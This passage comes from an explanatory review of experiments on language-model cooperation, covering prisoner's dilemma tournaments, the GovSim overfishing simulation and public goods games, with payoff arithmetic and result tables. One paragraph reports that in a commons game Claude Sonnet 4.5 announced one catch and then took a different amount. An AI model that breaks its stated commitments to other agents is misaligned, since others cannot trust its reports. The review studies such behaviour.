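Pal and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer, so a model that reasons in the text it writes could not make calculations like the ones above. Claude's switch to defection may therefore show only its first reaction to the word "maximize", and it might have done better if it could have written out its reasoning first.

The restriction did not affect all five models equally. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, and the researchers ran it at a high reasoning setting, so only its visible explanation was missing. Google also designed Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason before answering. These two models responded most sensibly to the chance of the game ending, which suggests that reasoning helps. But Gemini still switched to defecting when told to maximise its points, so reasoning can't explain the whole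 difference.

A smaller concern is that the letter L stood for cooperation in every prompt and always came first, so a model with a slight preference for L would look cooperative. This matters most for Llama, which chose L in all 50 trials even when the game had only one round.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) prompted models for each move with the usual 5/3/1/0 payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round, and the history with the current partner. They told each model to maximise its total score and to explain its reasoning before giving its move.

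In six of the seven tournaments, the players were two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten classic strategies. All 24 played one another. Strategies with high scores per move then gained copies at the expense of those with low scores, and the new population played again, for five phases in total. The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The models made 31,949 decisions across all seven tournaments.

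The more advanced pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, cooperated at these rates:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Telling a model to maximise its points does not always make it defect constantly. GPT-4o mini is a smaller relative of GPT-4o, which defected in the first round of every game in the experiment by Pal and colleagues. Written reasoning may explain the difference, but so may the stated chance of the game ending, the longer history or the phrase "total score". Neither experiment compared the same model on the same prompt with and without reasoning.

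The collapse in Gemini's cooperation in the last row was correct play. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, always defecting against grim trigger or tit-for-tat earns an average of 5.3 points per match, while steady cooperation earns 4. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini never defected first, and it had no players left by the third phase. But their average scores per move were close, at 2.21 and 2.17, because Gemini's average includes the later phases, when nearly all its partners defected too.

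In longer matches, where the chance of ending was 10%, Gemini made the short-sighted error, defecting in about 30% of its moves against grim trigger. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have done so in every match where either of them defected. Gemini averaged 21.9 points per match over 20 matches, while steady cooperation would earn about 29 in a match of average length. Part of that gap may be luck, since match lengths varied.

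Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the written reasoning drives the moves rather than being added afterwards to explain them. Two other language models checked whether a tenth of the explanations considered how long the match might last. Among the explanations they agreed on from the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, 146 of Gemini's 148 did, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. This shows that the reasoning and the moves are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with small models.

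Models that mentioned the chance of the match ending did not always use it in their decisions. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end, then cooperated to build trust for later rounds. Gemini cooperated in only one of the 146 cases where its explanation considered the length of the match. In that case, it miscalculated the average length as four rounds instead of 1.33. If the average had been four rounds, cooperating would have been the better choice against grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

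## Overfishing a shared lake

Social dilemmas with more than two players often involve a resource that grows back, such as the fish in a lake, but runs out if everyone takes too much. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation of this problem, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Most of the language models they tested used up the resource in the first month or soon after, which left each agent with about a sixth of what it could have had. Some models from 2025 and 2026 still fail at the same game, though usually less abruptly.

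### How the game works

Five agents, all copies of one language model, fish in a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish and can hold no more than that. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch. If the agents together ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, among those who still want more.
2. A "mayor" announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
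3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.
4. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything again.

The simulation stops after 12 months, but the prompt doesn't mention this. Each ton of fish earns an agent $1,000, and the prompt gives every agent the goal of optimizing its own income "in the long run over many months", so an agent's total catch is a fair measure of how well it serves its own interest. The prompt explains the doubling with an example but doesn't give the sustainable catch.

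If the lake holds h tons of fish and the agents catch x tons in total, the remaining h − x tons grow to 2(h − x). The stock doesn't shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h/2. The group can therefore sustainably catch half the stock every month, which is 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 tons per agent. Over 12 months, each agent gets 120 tons. If all five instead ask for as much as they can in the first month, each gets 20 tons and no fish are left.

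### When overfishing pays

The gap between 20 and 120 tons makes restraint look like the obvious choice, but each agent controls only its own catch. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the other four take 10. This leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. Whether the extra catch was worth it depends on what the group does next:

| From the second month on | Overfisher's total | Each other agent's total |
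|---|---|---|
| All catch 8 tons a month, so the lake stays at 80 | 108 | 98 |
| All catch 6 tons once, so the lake refills, then 10 a month | 126 | 116 |
| All grab what they can in month two | 36 | 26 |

In the second row, the overfisher catches more than the 120 tons it would have caught with restraint. The group must give up 20 tons of catch to refill the lake, but the overfisher gives up only 4 of them and has already gained 10. Overfishing therefore benefits the overfisher if the others share the reduction without protest, but not if they retaliate or leave the lake depleted. GovSim's agents can't fine one another or sign binding contracts, so they can respond only by arguing or by changing their own catches.

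An agent that asks for all the fish while the others ask for 10 tons each gets 60 tons and then nothing, half of what it would have caught by holding back. But if the others are going to empty the lake anyway, an agent gets 20 tons by joining in and only 10 by holding back. So everyone trying to take all the fish is an equilibrium, like mutual defection.

An agent has to make its first choice before anyone has spoken. If it thinks the other four will either all hold back or all grab, then over 12 months it should hold back when the chance that they all hold back is above one in seven. If the four decide independently, each must be at least 71% likely to hold back, because a single grabber can ruin the lake. The first case is closer to GovSim, where the agents are copies of one model, but the prompt doesn't tell them this.

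Overfishing is more often in an agent's interest near the end of the game. If the lake stays at 80 tons after one agent takes 20, that agent gains 10 tons at once and loses 2 in each later month. In a 12-month game, taking the 20 tons leaves the agent better off from month eight on, and so does taking the whole lake while the others hold back. In month 12, no agent has a selfish reason to leave any fish. But GovSim's agents don't know when the game will end. Taking the whole lake while the others hold back makes sense only for an agent that expects fewer than six months of fishing, counting the current one. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a prompt that includes the phrase "many months".

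The fishery's rules allow the lake to survive. *Kant-Q* (2026) tested simple learning programs with no language model in the same fishery, after training that gave weight to later catches. The lake survived all 12 months, and the programs caught an average of 113 tons. They took more than a sustainable share in 16% of cases and divided the fish unequally.

### Same arithmetic, different results

Piatti and colleagues wrote two other versions of the game, one about shepherds who share a pasture and one about factory owners who pollute a river. The arithmetic is the same in all three. Each model played each version five times at a temperature of zero.

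The paper reports fifteen models, though its tables list sixteen. Eleven of the sixteen never kept a resource going for the full 12 months, and on average their resources lasted less than two months. These eleven included GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and all the Llama models. Of the other five, GPT-4o had the best overall result, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs.

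| Model | Lake runs survived | Pasture runs survived | River runs survived | Average catch per agent at the lake (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 71 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 56 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 109 |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 33 |

GPT-4-turbo survived every run at the lake and none at the pasture, although a model that worked out the limit from the rules should do about equally well in all three versions. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because it involves only one quantity, fish, while the pasture has both sheep and grass. The models' training data may also have included a lot of text about overfishing.

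Survival is also an imperfect measure of self-interest. GPT-4o almost never overfished, but it was so cautious that each agent caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons. Each agent therefore missed out on 49 tons, about half of what it would have lost by emptying the lake in the first month.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the lake version with eight of the original models, running each three times. The same models succeeded and failed as before. They then changed the story again, to housemates who must clear trash before it makes the house unlivable, a version they describe as mathematically equivalent to the lake. Of eleven models, eight survived every run with trash, but only three survived every run with fish. They attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain. The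 agents also discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, which they never did at the lake.

GPT-4o mini was one of the models that changed. At the lake, every copy ended with exactly 20 tons, and the fishery collapsed in the first month. Twenty tons is an equal share of 100 tons among five agents, so the model may have divided the fish fairly without accounting for their need to breed. Greed is a less natural explanation, because this model never defected first in the tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros.

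### Knowing the limit and using it

To find out why most models failed, Piatti and colleagues gave them four kinds of short problems, 150 of each. They then compared each model's scores with how long its resource lasted. R² is the share of the variation in survival time that the scores account for.

| What the model had to do | R² with survival time |
|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock if everyone catches a given amount | 0.69 |
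| Choose its own catch, with no discussion | 0.92 |
| Work out the sustainable catch, assuming all catch the same | 0.76 |
| Work out the sustainable catch without that assumption | 0.82 |

The paper treats the last test as a measure of how well a model forms beliefs about other agents, and its introduction reports a correlation of 0.83 with survival time. (An R² of 0.82 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.91, so the two figures don't quite match.) But in that test the model only has to give the most that each fisherman can catch without shrinking the stock, and it is told nothing about what the others are like or what they have done. It can assume that everyone catches the same amount and divide by five, so the test mostly measures arithmetic. Stronger models also tend to do better at everything, so these correlations can't show which skill sustains a fishery.

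The second test predicts survival best, but it is nearly the same task as the first month of the game. Averaged over the three versions, no model chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time.

When the question stated that everyone catches the same amount, Llama 3 70B found the sustainable limit in at least 97% of problems in every version. When asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount at most 4% of the time. In the full game, it used up the resource in the first month of all 15 runs. It could calculate the limit but didn't apply it to its own choice, much as GPT-4 correctly predicted that its partner would alternate but kept choosing football.

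### "What if everyone did that?"

Piatti and colleagues tried to improve the models' choices with universalization, the idea from moral philosophy of judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. They added one sentence to each agent's memory. In the lake version, the sentence was a warning that the fish population would shrink next month if everyone caught more than a certain number of tons, which the program calculated from the current stock. In the river version printed in the paper, the number is 10, the sustainable amount for one agent.

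With this sentence, resources lasted four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units. The average leaves out two cases in which the resource already survived all 12 months. Claude 3 Haiku improved most at the lake. Its fish stock collapsed in the first month of every run without the sentence but survived every run with it, with an average catch of 109 tons.

The sentence prompts the agent to think about everyone's behavior, but it also gives the answer to the arithmetic problem. Haiku had found the sustainable catch in only 3% of the lake problems that didn't tell it to assume equal catches, so the number was useful to it. GPT-4o had survived every run at the lake without the sentence, but its average catch rose from 71 to 117 tons with it. Learning how much is safe to catch would lead an already cautious agent to take more fish, whereas a moral reason for restraint shouldn't.

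Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested this directly and also concluded that the prompt helps mostly because of the numbers in it. When they tried other styles of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* varied how abstract the prompt was and found that older models benefited a good deal from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the prompt only implied it.

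Trouble with the arithmetic doesn't explain every case. Llama 3 70B could already work out the limit, yet adding the sentence raised its surviving runs at the lake from none to five out of five. Seeing the limit at the moment of choosing probably helped this model. At the pasture, however, all of its runs still collapsed in the first month. Curvo and colleagues found that the lake collapsed in the first month with two small Llama 2 models, even when they were given the limit. With GPT-4o mini, by contrast, the catch rose from 20 tons per agent to the full 120.

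### What discussion changes

The agents can't talk until after the first catch, so discussion can't prevent a collapse in the first month. To measure its effect later in the game, Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs. Overuse rose by 22%, but resources lasted only about one month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance. At the lake, two of the four models survived longer without the chat, and none survived for less time. At the river, however, GPT-4o's average survival fell from 9.2 months to 2.4. The paper's abstract describes communication as "critical", which is stronger than these results support.

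When the agents talked, they used 54% of their messages to negotiate and 45% to share information or propose solutions. They used only about 1% to make excuses or punish someone. In most conversations, they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

The effect of talking is clearer in groups that mix different models. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o mini agent with four copies of DeepSeek-V3, a larger open model that manages the lake almost perfectly by itself. GPT-4o mini overfished in the first month. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent pointed out that GPT-4o mini had caught 20 tons and proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and GPT-4o mini agreed. It then cut its catches to a sustainable level, and the lake survived in every run.

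This group's results also suggest that the first large catch was short-sighted. The agents caught an average of 96 tons each, and the catches were so equal that GPT-4o mini can have averaged no more than about 106. When five DeepSeek agents fished together, each caught 119. GPT-4o mini would therefore probably have caught at least 13 tons more by holding back from the start, because the other agents' restraint didn't let the lake recover quickly enough for it to profit from the large catch.

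Other mixtures did worse. One run in three survived with two GPT-4o mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, and none survived with three GPT-4o mini agents. A group of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o mini also failed every time, lasting less than four months on average, so a majority of capable agents doesn't always prevent failure.

Piatti and colleagues tested a harder case by adding a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents who had already fished together for three months. The newcomer's prompt told it that it only wanted to make money and didn't care whether the lake would have fish in the future. Across all three versions of the game, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. Every run at the lake still survived, but none did at the pasture or the river. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch and reduced it after the others objected. Its overfishing doesn't count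 as short-sighted defection, since the prompt had told it to ignore the future.

An agreement reached in discussion also doesn't bind anyone. In a commons game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), three agents announce a catch before they choose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once announced that it would catch nothing and then took 5 fish, reasoning that the others had caught none, so the total would stay below the limit of 9. Another time, it announced 2 fish and took none, reasoning that the others might push the total too high. Agents can therefore break promises out of caution as well as greed. In GovSim, broken promises are easy to detect because the mayor reads out every catch.

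Better instructions can sometimes replace discussion. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents play GovSim without talking. One prompt asked each agent to predict what the others would do and respond to that. Another asked it to work out how the group should divide the resource, based on the shared situation and its own assigned role. The second prompt raised the total gain from 207 to 400. Predicting the partner had helped GPT-4 take turns in the Battle of the Sexes, but when agents share a lake, one that expects the others to overfish has less reason to limit its own catch.

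### Do newer models still fail?

Model size matters less than it did in 2024. Silverio and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, could sustain the shared resource. Van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports the newest results, covering eight models with five runs each. The basic version of the experiment has the same lake and group chat as GovSim, but each agent also needs 7 tons a month, from its catch or its savings, and permanently drops out if it falls short.

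| Model | Lake survived 12 months | Survived with nobody starving | Average months | Share of the maximum catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 2.6 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 11.0 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 10.0 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 12.0 | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 12.0 | 88% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 11.8 | 87% |
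| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 8.4 | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 12.0 | 59% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed about as badly as many of the 2024 models, but in a different way. Everyone took somewhat too much, but across all of Rehm's experiments, a single agent almost never took more than the whole group's sustainable catch. Small excesses are enough to deplete the stock quickly. If each agent catches 12 tons a month instead of 10, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and the third month's fishing empties the lake. Each agent ends up with 32 tons instead of 120.

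Survival rates and earnings again rank the models differently. GPT-5.4 Mini kept every lake alive and caught an average of exactly 7 tons a month, the minimum an agent needs. That comes to 84 tons over the year, 36 fewer than it could safely have taken. The model may have treated the one number in the rules as its target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost two out of five lakes but caught far more fish on average, because its lakes usually collapsed late.

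Rehm ran these games with extended reasoning switched off, and most of the eight models are small or mid-range, so the strongest current models may do better. The need for 7 tons also gives agents a reason to build up savings, which makes the game slightly different from the original. When Rehm let agents write binding rules and vote on them, Claude Haiku 4.5 survived four runs out of five. Across all eight models, survival without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Nearly every group failed in a harsher version, but restraint alone could not have saved them because the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents.

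We can call overuse a mistake only if we know what a selfish player would have done. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) calculated this for a similar game in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) shared an energy reserve that refilled over time. Each agent had to maintain its own electricity supply and couldn't communicate with the others. All three models preserved the reserve when the four agents' combined needs were no greater than the most it could replace in a round. When those needs were 10% or 20% above that amount, all three models drained the reserve and later had less electricity.

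The researchers then calculated how purely selfish players would use the same reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. Those players cut back enough to sustain it, which shows that selfishness alone didn't force the collapse. The models behaved more like players who cared much less about the future. But the calculation assumed that players could rely on one another to plan ahead. Each model shared the reserve with three copies that kept overdrawing it, so cutting back alone might only have left more for the others to take.

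## Reasoning models in a public goods game

In a public goods game, players choose how much to pay into a common fund, whereas the GovSim agents chose how much to take from a common lake. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed less than ordinary chat models in such a game. They attribute this to the reasoning itself, which they think leads models to make choices that benefit the individual and harm the group. Later experiments support this explanation only in part. Some of the free-riding (keeping one's own tokens while sharing in what others contribute) was also correct play under the rules.

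### The rules and the incentive

Seven agents, all copies of one model, play 15 rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Each agent joins one of two groups. Members of the first can reward and punish one another, and members of the second can't.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among that group's members.
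3. Each agent receives another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, one token buys either a reward of 1 token for another member or a punishment that costs the target 3. Agents keep whatever they don't spend.

Before any rewards or punishments, an agent that contributes c tokens in a group of N earns

(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N + 20.

If everyone contributes everything, each agent earns 0 + 32 + 20 = 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributes, each earns 40.

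In a group of seven, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it. If the other six contribute fully, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens ends the round with 67.4, 15.4 more than the 52 it would have earned by contributing them. But if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and ends with 49.4, less than if it had contributed. Five punishment tokens would remove only 15, so free-riding would still earn slightly more.

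Each punisher gives up 1 token and gets back about 4.6 in every later round in which the punishment leads the free-rider to contribute 20. A selfish agent can therefore have good reason to join the group with sanctions and help enforce contributions there. But it would do better still if others paid for the punishment, and it loses its token for nothing if the free-rider doesn't change.

### Contributions, earnings and punishment

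Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each model five times, except o1-preview and o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, which they could afford to run only once. The first four models in the table are ordinary chat models and the rest are reasoning models. All figures except the percentages are tokens per agent per round.

| Model | Contributed | Earned | Would earn without punishment | Rounds in the group with sanctions |
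|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 48.9 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 48.6 | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 37.0 | 47.5 | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 41.5 | 46.6 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 28.0% |

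The "without punishment" figures follow from the rules. Each contributed token becomes 1.6, so average earnings should be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. Rewards don't change the average, because they only move tokens from one agent to another. Each punishment token lowers the group's total by four, because the punisher spends one and the target loses three.

Punishment explains why o3-mini-high earned the least of all the models even though it contributed the most of any reasoning model. Its agents should have averaged 47.5 tokens but averaged 37.0. Under the game's rules, only punishment can account for the gap, and it would take about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round. The agents would have earned more by doing nothing. GPT-4o earned the most, despite contributing a middling amount, because its agents almost never punished.

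GPT-4o mini, an ordinary model, contributed more than any reasoning model but earned less than o1-preview and o3-mini-low, again because of punishment.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based the game on a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens and punished more often than they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished. Punishment may also work less well among models. In people, adding a punishment stage raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found no gain for models of any size tested. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, so punishment gave agents no reason to contribute. The losses of o3-mini-high would fit the same pattern.

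### Four patterns and the reasons given

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models by how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds:

- The four ordinary models became more cooperative. One Llama agent contributed 10 tokens in round 1, 18 in round 3 and all 20 by round 6.
- o1-mini moved towards contributing nothing.
- o3-mini at low and medium settings hardly changed. One agent at the medium setting contributed exactly 10 tokens in every round.
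- o1-preview and o3-mini-high swung between cooperating and defecting. Because each had a single run, the swings may say little about how these models usually play.

The agents also had to justify each choice, and GPT-4o classified the justifications. When explaining which group they had joined, both the cooperative models and o1-mini cited maximising their payoff in about 94% of cases, but they differed over how to do it. When explaining their contributions, the cooperative models argued in 91.5% of cases that giving would encourage others to cooperate, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. o1-mini based 35.9% of its justifications on equilibrium play, compared with 3.6% for the cooperative models.

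Agents that justified cooperating sometimes reasoned less accurately than agents that justified defecting. In round 6, a Llama agent wrote that contributing 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". But in a group of seven, an agent gets back less than a quarter of what it contributes, so contributing lowers its own payoff unless it changes what the others do. The agent did add that its contribution might influence how others handed out rewards. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that contributing nothing maximised its payoff, which was correct for that round.

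### Which part of the free-riding was a mistake

That o1-mini agent had cooperated at first, joining the group with sanctions in round 1 and contributing 10 tokens. Other members punished it so heavily that it finished the round with about −11 tokens. In round 2, it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, and it was still contributing nothing in round 10.

Much of this was correct. In a group of two or more without sanctions, every contributed token costs the contributor at least 0.2 tokens in that round, whatever the others do. The program also gave the agents new numbers each round, so the others could not recognise this agent later and repay it for contributing. Leaving a group that had just taken so much from it was also a reasonable precaution.

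Reshuffling the numbers rules out reciprocity between individuals, but agents saw everyone's recent contributions, so they could all stop contributing once anyone free-rode. With T = 67.4, R = 52 and P = 40, the grim trigger formula gives a minimum δ of 0.56. The prompts printed in the paper number the rounds without giving the total, so the agents had no known last round to reason back from. The threat is fragile, though, because a single lapse by any of the seven agents ends cooperation for everyone.

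The weaker part of the agent's reasoning was judging the group with sanctions by one bad round. The agent also missed an easy gain. Under the formula in the prompt, an agent alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for every token it contributes. If all seven agents are free-riding in one group and earning 40 each, any of them can earn 52 by moving to the empty group and contributing everything. An o1-preview agent worked this out in round 14. Missing this gain is an error but not short-sighted defection, because a contribution made alone benefits nobody else.

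The group averages don't show whether an individual o1-mini agent would have earned more by contributing. Llama's agents earned 7 tokens a round more than o1-mini's, but each of them had six other Llama agents as partners. A lone contributor among six o1-mini agents might only have subsidised them. If one agent had free-ridden among six GPT-4o agents that kept up their usual contributions and didn't punish it, it would have earned about 59 tokens a round instead of 48. The paper didn't mix models in any experiment, so it didn't test whether the ordinary models would keep cooperating with a determined free-rider in the group.

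The agents' aim is also unclear, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave them no goal. The prompts showed each agent its running total, and the sample history also lists the agent's rank in each round. A model that tried to rank high would have a reason to punish, since it could spend 1 token to take 3 from a rival. Most of the justifications suggest that the models set themselves the goal of earning as much as they could.

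### Whether reasoning is the cause

*Corrupted by Reasoning* compares reasoning models with ordinary ones, but the comparison is a weak test of the claim in its title. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the ordinary models also reasoned, because the prompt told every agent to write its reasons before choosing. Only o3-mini was tested at several levels of reasoning, and with more reasoning its contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, while its earnings fell.

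Further tests suggest that o1-mini wasn't calculating very closely. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, players lost less by contributing and gained more from full cooperation, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. When they described the game as a community project, the share of its contributions that were 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69% to 46%. Each result comes from a single run.

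*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning more directly. In its public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and contributes all or none of them to a shared fund, which is doubled and split equally among the four. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of single-round games. When Li and Shirado made it write 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. The model and the game were the same throughout, so the instructions to reason reduced cooperation here.

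This was an improvement for a selfish player, who loses 50 points in a single round by contributing 100 and getting 50 back. But this prompt also gave no goal, and it described future interaction as uncertain. In one trial, GPT-4o's list of steps ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest, so the extra steps may have changed the model's goal as well as how carefully it pursued it.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary and reasoning models from four companies:

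| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% |

The last pair is the cleanest comparison because it is one model with its reasoning off and on. In the other three pairs, the companies may have changed much else in training. The last pair also shows the smallest difference, at 6 percentage points.

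In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These figures match how much more a group earned in total than if its members had kept every point, which can be at most 4,000. Including the points they started with, each GPT-4o agent earned about 1,980 and each o1 agent about 1,190. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but those partners contributed less as the rounds went on. When one o1 agent plays with three GPT-4o agents, free-riding earns it more than steady mutual contribution only while the three contribute more than two-thirds of the time. The o1 agents had less reason to look ahead in round 1, because Li and Shirado hadn't told them there would be another round.

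Affonso found almost no effect of reasoning in two models that he tested with thinking switched off and on. Across ten cooperation games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the opposite of Li and Shirado's result. The models without thinking still wrote a visible explanation, so this comparison doesn't show what happens with no reasoning at all. (In *The Memory Curse* (2026), removing written reasoning made cooperation unstable, with large differences between runs.)

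In Affonso's data, the company that trained a model predicted its cooperation better than whether it reasoned. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated about 70% of the time. OpenAI's models didn't follow a single trend, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

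Two features of the data complicate these comparisons. Affonso lists GPT-5 Nano as a model without thinking, but OpenAI designed the GPT-5 family to reason, so its low cooperation rate could support the claim that reasoning reduces cooperation. The larger models met only scripted partners, while the smaller ones also met each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had just seen its partner cooperate before 72% of its choices, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of the gap between them reflects how their partners behaved.

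### What newer models do

The reasoning models in the two 2025 papers are now several generations old. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three later ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner, which always rewarded cooperation and left some defections unpunished. They cooperated in only 18% of rounds with an extortionate partner, which often exploited them and cooperated just enough to tempt them back.

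The refusal to cooperate in the second figure probably lowered the models' scores, even though it looks like sound self-defence. Under an extortionate strategy of this type, the two players' average payoffs rise together. In a long match, a selfish player facing an extortioner maximises its own earnings by cooperating throughout, even though the extortioner earns more. Refusing makes sense if the partner might relent, but these scripted partners never did.

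De Melo and colleagues also tried a game in which cooperating always earns the player more, whatever the partner does. Older models without built-in reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the three newer models cooperated every time. Even when the researchers limited the newer models' reasoning, those models still did better than the older ones, so training probably accounts for part of the improvement.

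In *CoopEval* (2026), newer models, with and without reasoning, nearly always defected when the game had no mechanism to support cooperation. Models can also give too much. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six copies of a model 40 units each and ten rounds to contribute a total of 120 units to a shared pool, which is 20 each if split equally. If the group fell short, everyone lost their remaining units with a probability that the researchers varied and stated in the prompt.

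When the probability of loss was zero, paying in was a waste, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B still paid in about 20 units each, and Grok 4.20 paid 37. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. The basic prompt stated no goal, as in the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. When Huynh and colleagues then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Haiku's and Flash-Lite's contributions in the zero-risk game fell to almost nothing.

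The same instruction did not turn them into free-riders when the risk was high. At a 90% chance of loss, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna each contributed about 20 units. This was the right choice if the others did the same, since it guaranteed an agent 20 units, while withholding would have left it with 4 on average. At a 10% chance, withholding would have left it with 36 on average, but Haiku and Flash-Lite still contributed about 20. Only Luna cut its contribution substantially, to 7.7.

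## Reminding a model that every round counts

A reasoning model that defects too often may be unable to sustain cooperation, or it may be able to but choose the best move for one round instead of for the whole game. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tried to find out which by adding a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that every round counts. The reminder made a small reasoning model cooperate more steadily with generous partners, but hardly changed a small chat model. However, they tested the sentence on only one model of each kind, and it almost tells the model the right answer.

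### Generous and extortionate partners

The models played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual 5/3/1/0 payoffs. The prompt included the exact number of rounds, the record so far and the goal of maximising the total score. The partners were four programs whose probability of cooperating depends only on the previous round. The two generous programs start by cooperating, keep cooperating as long as the model does, and sometimes forgive a defection. The two extortionate programs start by defecting, never cooperate right after the model defects, and sometimes defect even right after it cooperates.

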